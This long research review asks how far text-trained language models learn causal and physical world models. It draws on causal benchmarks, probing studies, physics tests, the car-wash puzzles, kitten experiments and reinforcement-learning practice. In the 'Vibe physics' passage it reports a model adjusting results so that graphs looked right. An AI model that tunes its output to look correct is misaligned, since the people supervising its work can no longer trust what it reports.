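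This is the best evidence that a passive learner can become an active one, but it holds under several conditions. The records contained interventions chosen by an expert, along with their results, across many arrangements of causes. The worlds were small, with no feedback loops and few possible experiments. Above all, the agent had to be able to intervene during the test, because watching alone was not enough. It had learned from the records how to find causes, but it still had to find them in each new world. The imagined reader could learn the same method from scientific papers, but it could not flip the switch on the pump. Lampinen and colleagues also expect that agents with some active training will usually do better than purely passive ones.

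### Causal questions on paper

Early causal tests of language models mostly covered familiar causes, and Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that models did very well on them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes this accuracy as state of the art but notes that researchers dispute whether it came from causal reasoning. Test designers then tried to stop models from relying on general knowledge. In Corr2Cause, models are told which variables correlate and must work out which causal conclusions follow. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) explains that this is meant to separate inference from the recall of common sense. CLadder, from 2023, contains questions at all three of Pearl's levels about causal systems described in words. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), models in 2025 still scored close to chance on CounterBench, a set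 of formal questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

People also make mistakes in this kind of reasoning. Suppose that either a burst pipe or heavy rain can flood a cellar. Someone who finds the cellar flooded and then learns that it rained heavily should think a burst pipe less likely than before, because the rain already explains the water. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave people and four models problems with this structure. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct pattern overall and showed this "explaining away", while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not show it. Both people and models mistakenly treated independent causes as related.

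More recent tests use broader questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widely used. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent answers often hide gaps in the causal story. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because such questions have no single correct answer. Half of the score depends on whether the answer spells out each causal link, not on whether the link is real. The judge was GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company as the top scorer.

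### Models that choose their own experiments

A system that chooses its own experiments has to decide both what to test and what the results mean. Psychologists study this with a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called "blickets", on it. In some versions any blicket is enough (an "or" rule), and in others two have to be present together (an "and" rule). When an experimenter chooses the evidence, young children often discover "and" rules that adults miss, because adults tend to assume an "or" rule. In 2025 GX-Chen and colleagues found the same bias toward "or" rules in language models, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026).

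In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and six models choose their own tests to find out which two of four objects could work the machine, and by what rule. There were 32 possible answers at the start.

| Who chose the tests | "And" rule: fully solved | "Or" rule: fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
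| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 solved the "and" rule 92% of the time, compared with 67% for adults, and needed slightly fewer tests when it succeeded. Samiei and colleagues stress that even the strong models generally fell short of the top human participants on "and" rules. But they define top participants as those who made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

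Their results for people bear more directly on reading. Each adult who chose tests was paired with one who only watched the tests and their results. With an "and" rule, 69% of the choosers identified the right objects, but only 45% of the watchers did so from the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. The watchers had the information they needed, so their difficulty must lie in how people learn, and a perfect reader might not have it. The third group was more like a reader who has a question but can find only the answers to other people's questions.

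Models do less well when the evidence is misleading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones for dangerous missions in *CausalGame*. Each model could use up to ten test flights and 200 drones, and could inspect only the drones that came back. In one scenario, a working antenna revealed the drone to enemy radar, so drones whose antennas had broken were more likely to survive. Most of the drones that came back therefore had damaged antennas, which wrongly suggested making antennas stronger. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68%, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the written explanation, so the good designs seem to have come mostly from trial and error.

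Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied where such reasoning fails. They simulated organisms with 20 genes, gave the genes invented names and hid one fault in each organism. Seven models could raise, lower or block any gene's activity, and then had to name the fault and restore the organism to health. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but found the fault in only 55% of them. A model can restore an organism without finding the fault because a change to one gene can compensate for a fault in another.

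When more than one fault could explain the symptoms, the models chose experiments that could help tell the true fault from another only slightly more often than random selection would (24.1% compared with 19.2%). They ran so many experiments that 91% of sessions included at least one result that could help in this way, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. Gogleva and colleagues then showed the models complete records with two possible faults. When the records included the results expected from each fault, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, they were right 51% to 74% of the time.

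So the models could run the experiments and read the results, but their weak point was working out what each explanation implied. More opportunities to act would not by themselves improve that reasoning. The models in both studies are also older than the best now available, and their scores do not isolate what text alone can teach.

### What doing well in changed conditions requires

Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its design and training. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions immediately, without experimenting on the patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

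The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. In the factory, suppose an agent has to bet on whether the valve is open without seeing it. Someone tells the agent that the pump has been switched on by hand and that there is a chance *p* that the valve has also been forced shut. If the pump controls the valve, the chance that the valve is open is 0.8 × (1 − *p*). A perfect agent bets on "open" until *p* reaches 0.375, where this chance falls to 0.5, and then changes its bet. Anyone who finds that turning point can calculate the 0.8 from it. If the valve controls the pump instead, the agent changes its bet as soon as *p* rises above zero. The agent's bets therefore show whether the pump controls the valve or the valve controls the pump, which no one could work out from the logbook.

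The theorem assumes that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, knows which change has happened, and makes decisions that do not alter the environment. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and it does not hold in a few finely balanced environments. If the agent is good but not perfect, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causes. Richens and Everitt expected the assumption about decisions could be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result in this direction.

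Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. Each goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, and the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true chance that an action leads from one state to another, its decisions determine an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

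√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.06. The method gives the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, it could aim for a valve to open more than 70 times in 100 tries, or to open 70 times or fewer. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and changing the threshold narrows down the probability that the valve opens.

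This proof requires a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, with fixed rules, at least two possible actions and a way to get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model. Pursuing many goals demands less causal knowledge than coping with many changes. For example, an agent could know how the pump and valve will respond to everything it can do without knowing which affects the other. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the information in a world model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense.

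Neither theorem requires an agent to have learned its model by acting, so it could have learned the model from a manual that contained enough information. But together with the causal hierarchy theorem, Richens and Everitt's result limits what an agent can learn from a record. If the record fits two different sets of causes, some change in conditions will call for different decisions depending on which set is real, and the agent cannot tell from the record which decision to make, however well it reads. The models that restored organisms without finding the fault do not contradict this, because each had to fix only one organism under one set of conditions.

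## What text-trained models get right and wrong about the physical world

A theorem that a capable agent must contain a world model does not show whether any language model has one. Researchers look for world models by examining the numbers inside a network and by giving it physical problems to see where it goes wrong.

### Geography inside a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for geography inside Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They ran thousands of place names through each model and saved the vector for the last token of each name. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that reads some fact from a network's inner states. Their probe multiplied each number in the vector by a weight and added the results to get a latitude, then did the same with other weights to get a longitude. Fitting it meant choosing the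 weights *W* that make

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

as small as possible. Here *A* contains the vectors, *Y* contains the true coordinates, and the second term penalises large weights.

A vector in the smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 numbers, so a probe has enough weights to fit many sets of coordinates by luck and must be tested on names left out of the fitting. The probe worked on those names too, and similar probes could recover the release dates of songs, books and films. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country or US state out of the fitting, the probe put its towns in roughly the right direction from everywhere else, but not in the right place. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used the same data and found that places and dates lie along curved shapes inside the model. Llama 2 was trained without maps, but its training text included many articles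 with coordinates, and far more with passing references to one town being an hour's drive north of another.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To show that a network uses it, researchers have to change the network's inner state and see whether the output changes. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Like the model in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, their network learned a board game, in this case Othello, only from lists of moves. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The training moves came from random games, with one token for each playable square, and nobody gave the network the rules or told it there was a board.

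The network learned to predict legal moves, and a probe could read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's inner states. Li and colleagues then altered those states until the probe read a different colour on one square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a very simple probe is enough if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

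Ordinary language models have less tidy maps than this. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) probed several of them while they answered spatial questions. The best probes explained only about 40% of the variation in positions (an R² of 0.4). Changing the models' internal states shifted their answers, but the states that mattered for one type of question had little in common with those that mattered for another, whereas an animal can use the same mental map for many purposes.

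### Good directions from a bad map

The Othello network chose legal moves almost every time, but this adds only weak evidence that it kept track of the board. To show why, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will choose a legal one in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of where any disc is.

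They proposed stricter tests. If two different series of moves lead to the same position, a network with the right world model should allow the same continuations after both. If the two series lead to different positions, the network should allow some continuation after one that it doesn't allow after the other.

For a realistic case, the researchers took the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan and computed the shortest route between each pair. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained a network on 2.9 million of these routes. When they gave it new pairs of points, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal states 91% of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the network often allowed different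 continuations after each. It scored 0.10 for consistency, where 1 is perfect.

Another network learned from 91 million random walks through the same streets. It scored 0.50 for consistency and distinguished different positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that its directions implied. Some streets labelled "northwest" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because adding the same number of them to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

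The researchers also simulated detours by replacing some of each network's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes after training on shortest routes | Valid routes after training on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network with the absurd map coped with a detour at every other turn, so an incoherent map does less harm than the drawing suggests. The first network failed because it was trained on a list of shortest routes, which never shows anyone recovering from a wrong turn. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on the stricter tests and one trained on championship games did badly. This is a problem for a system that learns only by reading, because people mostly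 write down what worked.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but it took Newton to say what force keeps it in orbit. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also pick up Newton's law:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The force *F* depends on the masses of the sun and the planet, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the distance *r* between them. *G* is a constant.

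Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. If the network already represented masses and distances, it should have needed few examples to learn this, but its answers were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different one to the network's answers for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

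In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to the tokens. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started out with unrelated vectors, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only 2 positions, the scores were 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network that used 100 positions also made better long-range predictions. So training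 on prediction did not favour Newton's account over Kepler's, and the researchers got Newton's only by limiting the network to 2 past positions.

None of these networks was trained on text about taxis or planets. A language model doesn't have to infer the law of gravity from a list of positions, because thousands of books state it, so the orbit studies are more relevant to discovering laws than to learning them from text. They do show that a network can make near-perfect predictions without representing what produces the data.

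There is some evidence of similar inconsistency in language models, but it is old. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when two incomplete sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it scored only 0.21 for consistency about which further clues were possible. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and 10 of the 450 force values, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could recite Newton's law. But the researchers hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces, and a person might have missed it too.

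### Calculating with known laws

When a question states which physics applies, the best models now calculate about as well as specialists. In the current results for *Physics* (2025), a university-level test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 90% of 602 problems right, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, gets 88.5%.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used research problems instead. Physicists contributed 50 calculations with unpublished answers, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. One is to find the width of the first disturbances that appear just above the surface of a flat plate as a fluid flows over it. Solving it requires writing a simulation of the flow and measuring the result.

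GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the physicists found errors in their own solutions. Without the web it still solved 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This is the clearest example so far of the benefits of reading, though both models also learned from images and from practice. The one problem that no model solved gave a curve and required finding an equation that would produce it, which is the reverse of a normal calculation.

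Progress here has been fast. In *Vibe physics* (March 2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described supervising an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a complete research paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. But the model had copied its central formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and had adjusted results to make the graphs look right. It also kept reverting to textbook conventions when the paper used others. A whole paper is much harder to get right than a one-day calculation, so part of the difference between the two reports is due to the tasks.

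### Worlds with different laws

Models' habit of returning to textbook physics matters more when that physics is wrong. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which had also learned from images. The models had to infer each world's laws from 10 to 12 observations, restate them precisely and use them to predict new cases. Each model made five attempts at each world.

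In one world, a push produces a steady speed, not a steady acceleration, so *F* = *mv* replaces Newton's *F* = *ma*. In another, which follows Aristotle, heavy things fall faster and carts stop when nobody pushes them. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each world. In the *F* = *mv* world, Gemini put Newton's law back into its rules in four of its five attempts, even though the observations ruled it out.

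None of the 15 attempts passed in the third world, where every measurable quantity, such as the swing of a spring or the warmth of a cup, shrinks by 1% a second. The models made 60 numerical predictions about this world. All 60 had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Although the models had stated the new rule, most of these errors came from calculating with the old one, treating energy as the thing that shrinks. For example, a spring that starts with a 10 cm swing should swing 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds in this world. In real physics a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy shrank by 1% a second, the swing would be 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6 cm.

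Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem in their open what-if questions, where models' answers drifted from the premise as they got longer. When Zhang's models reviewed an attempt that contained a mistake, they reported no error at least two-thirds of the time.

The pass rates understate how well the models did, because Zhang marked very strictly. One attempt at Aristotle's world lost marks for using the word "denser", since density was a forbidden concept. GPT-5.5 found the right rules for the *F* = *mv* world every time, and failed three attempts only because its lists of rules were badly organised. Nobody gave the test to people, who might also use the concept of energy out of habit. The wrong numbers in the shrinking world are harder to excuse, because in many cases the models had the correct rate available.

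### Walking to the car wash

Everyday problems need far less physics, but people seldom mention everything that matters when they describe them. In February 2026 someone asked four chat systems whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how much more probable each of seven models made "walk" than "drive" at different distances, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. Six of the seven gave walking the higher probability for a car wash 100 metres away, however the researchers phrased the question. Driving became more probable as the distance increased, in much the same way for both trips, though it was somewhat more probable for the car wash throughout. The models treated the need for the car as one more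 reason to drive, like rain, when it should have decided the answer at any distance.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question correctly in all 100 trials when a short set of instructions told it how to reason, but at most 30% of the time when the same instructions were part of a longer set.

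*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such mistakes are, using 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included distracting numbers. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't then give a plan. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 55%, GPT-5.5 scored 46%, and eight scored below 30%.

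These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had fooled a strong model and rewrote the ones that hadn't. In some of the failures, the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1, for example, recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway in 44% of cases. When the researchers asked models about such cases without the surrounding task, the models often showed the relevant knowledge. This is not very surprising, since they had already mentioned the problem once. It doesn't show that a model had the knowledge when it missed the problem completely.

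Tests of spatial sense have a different problem, which is that people may fail them too. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) described layouts in words and asked increasingly hard questions about them. Models that handled the simple questions did less than half as well when they had to imagine the scene from another viewpoint. But people who read the same descriptions got none of the viewpoint questions right in any of eight languages. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of keeping a whole layout in mind from text alone. A score of exactly zero might also mean that the questions were unclear. Under either explanation, the test can't identify something that people have and models lack.

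### Whether pictures or newer models close the gap

There is little sign that models trained on images avoid these mistakes, as they should if the mistakes came from never having seen the world. In *The Model Says Walk*, the only model that preferred driving was GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the text-only models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 both scored 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also trained on images, sound and video, scored 28%. The comparison is rough because these models differ in many other ways, but it fits the small gain from pictures in the tests of embodied knowledge.

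An older result gives mixed evidence that training on images helps. In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) tested whether models could sort phrases by how they look or sound, such as by whether the words rhyme or one letter is a capital. Most text-only models of the time scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, even with 50 worked examples. GPT-4o, which was also trained on images, did much better, but other models trained on images did not show the same improvement, and Lee and Lim could not explain the difference. A more basic obstacle for all these models is that they receive text as tokens, which hide the letters in a word.

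Text-trained models are strongest on physical facts that people write down and then use in further writing, such as where towns are or how a formula works. They are weaker on conditions that nobody bothers to state, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, and on rules that conflict with what most documents say. The models can state many of these unstated conditions when asked directly, but they have not reliably learned when to bring them up, and reporting bias leaves few written examples of people doing so.

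Calculation has improved much faster than everyday judgement. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.4. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14%, 9 points lower than the much older DeepSeek-R1. Neither the car-wash studies nor Zhang's included GPT-6 Astra or any other model released since September 2026, so the newest models may no longer make these particular mistakes.

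## What a system gains by acting and seeing the results

Training on pictures did little to correct language models' mistakes about the physical world, possibly because nothing the models did affected what they saw next. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much this kind of control matters for kittens.

### Two kittens on a carousel

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs on a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled a cart carrying the other. Both saw much the same scenery, but only the walking kitten caused the changes in what it saw. The researchers then placed each kitten on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a solid surface just beneath one half and a drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while the carried kittens gave no sign of telling the two halves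 apart, as Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) recount in *Rediscovering Richard Held*.

Held's team then tested whether the carried kittens could see the drop but had become too passive to react. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten passed the cliff test with the walking eye and failed it with the riding eye. Held found something similar in people wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. They learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they controlled it themselves.

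Other laboratories had trouble repeating the kitten result, and some found that people could adapt to prisms without moving at all. One team suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention. It let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads. None of these kittens walked, but they learned to recognise the drop. Inattention might also explain the results for the two eyes, since a kitten may look around less when carried. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* describes another criticism, that the carried kittens may have seen exactly what the others saw and lacked only the link between sight and movement.

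Children are better evidence about understanding because they can talk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments with two-year-olds who had a form of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, and who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. When researchers hid an object under one of several cups and turned the tray halfway round, 12 of them found it as often as healthy children of the same age. In a harder search task, 14 of them did better than healthy children. They were also better at using words such as "behind" and "in front of".

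Healthy babies get better at finding hidden toys after some weeks of crawling or using a baby-walker. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around helps but is not necessary, and they warn against concluding too much from children whose brains may develop differently. The groups were also small. But the review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* describes a study of 96 children and adolescents with the disease, which found that they had normal intelligence.

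All of these children could reach for nearby things, and by talking they could get adults to move the rest, which may have taught them what other children learn by exploring. Even the carried kitten could see the room, so it had more information than the imagined reader. These studies suggest that a learner can do without walking if it has something worth watching or some other way to affect what happens, but they don't show what happens to a learner that has neither.

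### One round of practice

Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can make two identical copies of a model and let only one practise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such practice. The engineers took a model that had learned by predicting text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check.

Suppose the problem is how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5. The model writes 16 separate solutions, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. Four of them arrive at 15, which is correct. The other twelve are wrong, and several of them say 21 because they include numbers like 032. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward *r* of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The training program then scores each solution against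 the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the network to make every token in the correct solutions slightly more probable and every token in the wrong ones slightly less so, in proportion to the scores. If only one solution in 16 had been correct, it would have scored +3.87, so rare successes count for more. Each score applies to a whole solution rather than to the step that made it succeed, so the program strengthens useless sentences along with helpful ones. The helpful steps gain more than the rest only over many problems.

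DeepSeek's run had 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, and the model produced about 5.3 million solutions in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try alternative methods much more often, although the engineers gave it no worked solutions to imitate during the run.

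Each check of an answer gave the model at most one bit of outside information, so all the checks together gave it less than a megabyte, whereas it had already read trillions of tokens. But a learner can work out a great deal for itself if it gets a reliable signal of when it has succeeded, so these figures don't show that nearly all the ability came from the text. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, started with only the rules and learned from about 5 million games against itself, each of which also ended in a single bit, won or lost. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

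### New abilities or old ones made reliable

If all 16 solutions are wrong, the average reward is 0, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore can't learn from the hardest problems, which would teach it the most. This kind of practice works only on problems that the model already solves occasionally, so researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or brings out those that the model learned from text.

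Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 72% chance of solving a problem in 128 attempts. With one attempt, models that had practised did better than their base models, the versions before practice. With many attempts, the base models overtook them. On one set of problems, a large base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers read a sample of its successes on hard problems and usually found at least one sound solution, so most were not lucky guesses.

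More recent evidence shows that practice can improve a model while changing little of its output. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with practice. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the practiced model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from practice. Making the base model begin with "Alright", and changing nothing else, produced about a third of the gain.

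The word "Alright" contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the extra problems it got right after that opening. The other replacements are harder to interpret. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on two moves out of fifty may win because of it, but that doesn't mean the player already knew how to win. Similarly, the base model could write most of a solution, but it often chose wrongly at the few points where the choice mattered, and practice had improved those choices.

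*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making simple steps more reliable can create new abilities. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 4.5 million attempts, which is effectively never. If practice raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about once in five attempts. Someone could call this a new ability or the same ability made more reliable, and there is no sharp line between the two.

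Testing when practice helps requires knowing exactly what a model has read, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Practising on problems of that length made the models more consistent, but they solved no more of the problems than before when given 128 attempts at each. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, helped with those and with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved before.

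These researchers also varied how often the original text included a second kind of story, such as one about teachers when most of the problems were about zoos. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the text or less, later practice on it failed. When it made up 1%, practice worked even on the longest problems. So practice could take the models well beyond what they had read, but only if they had already read a little about the subject.

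Written examples can also supply this starting point later. Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it about 20 worked solutions from a teacher, then let it practise. They repeated this three times. With 256 attempts, the resulting models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems than the base models, while ordinary practice made almost no difference. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through practice to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that could solve each part but had seen no combined examples didn't improve.

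Most of these experiments concern mathematics, where a model works alone until it gives its answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and questions such as "What nationality is the director of this film?" The model had to find the director's name before it could search for the nationality. One copy learned by imitating expert searches for 200 questions. Another practised on the same questions and was told only whether its answers were right. The table shows how many of 100 new problems of each type the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

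| Type of problem | Base model | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

This experiment is the most like the kitten one, because one copy of the model followed someone else's path and the other found its own. On the problems where each search depended on the last, the practised copy solved nine that the imitator never did, and the imitator solved one that the practised copy never did. Zhai and colleagues conclude that practice gave the model new abilities. But compared with the base model, the practised copy gained five of these problems and lost one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had also assembled the expert searches from notes on which paragraphs contained the answers, rather than recording a real person's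 searches, and better examples might have taught the imitator more.

Imitation works better in other cases. Yue and colleagues found that smaller models could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's written solutions, even where their own practice had not produced any. Someone has to find a method first, but readers can often learn it once it is written down.

### Freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such agents do real jobs on a computer. It consists of 240 projects from the freelance market, including architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and games, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which helped create the index, says the median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200. An agent has to complete each project by itself. Human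 judges then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the highest score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's newest model, up from 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

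The index tests how well a system can use its knowledge, which is what the imagined reader would find hardest. An agent designing a building can look at its drawing, notice that a door opens into a wall, and fix the mistake. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from practice, because newer models also differ in size and in what they have read. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions. Each freelancer received a clear brief, but much of an architect's job is finding out what the client wants.

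### Robots and laboratories

Language models have also become much better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test called RoboDojo Sim, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

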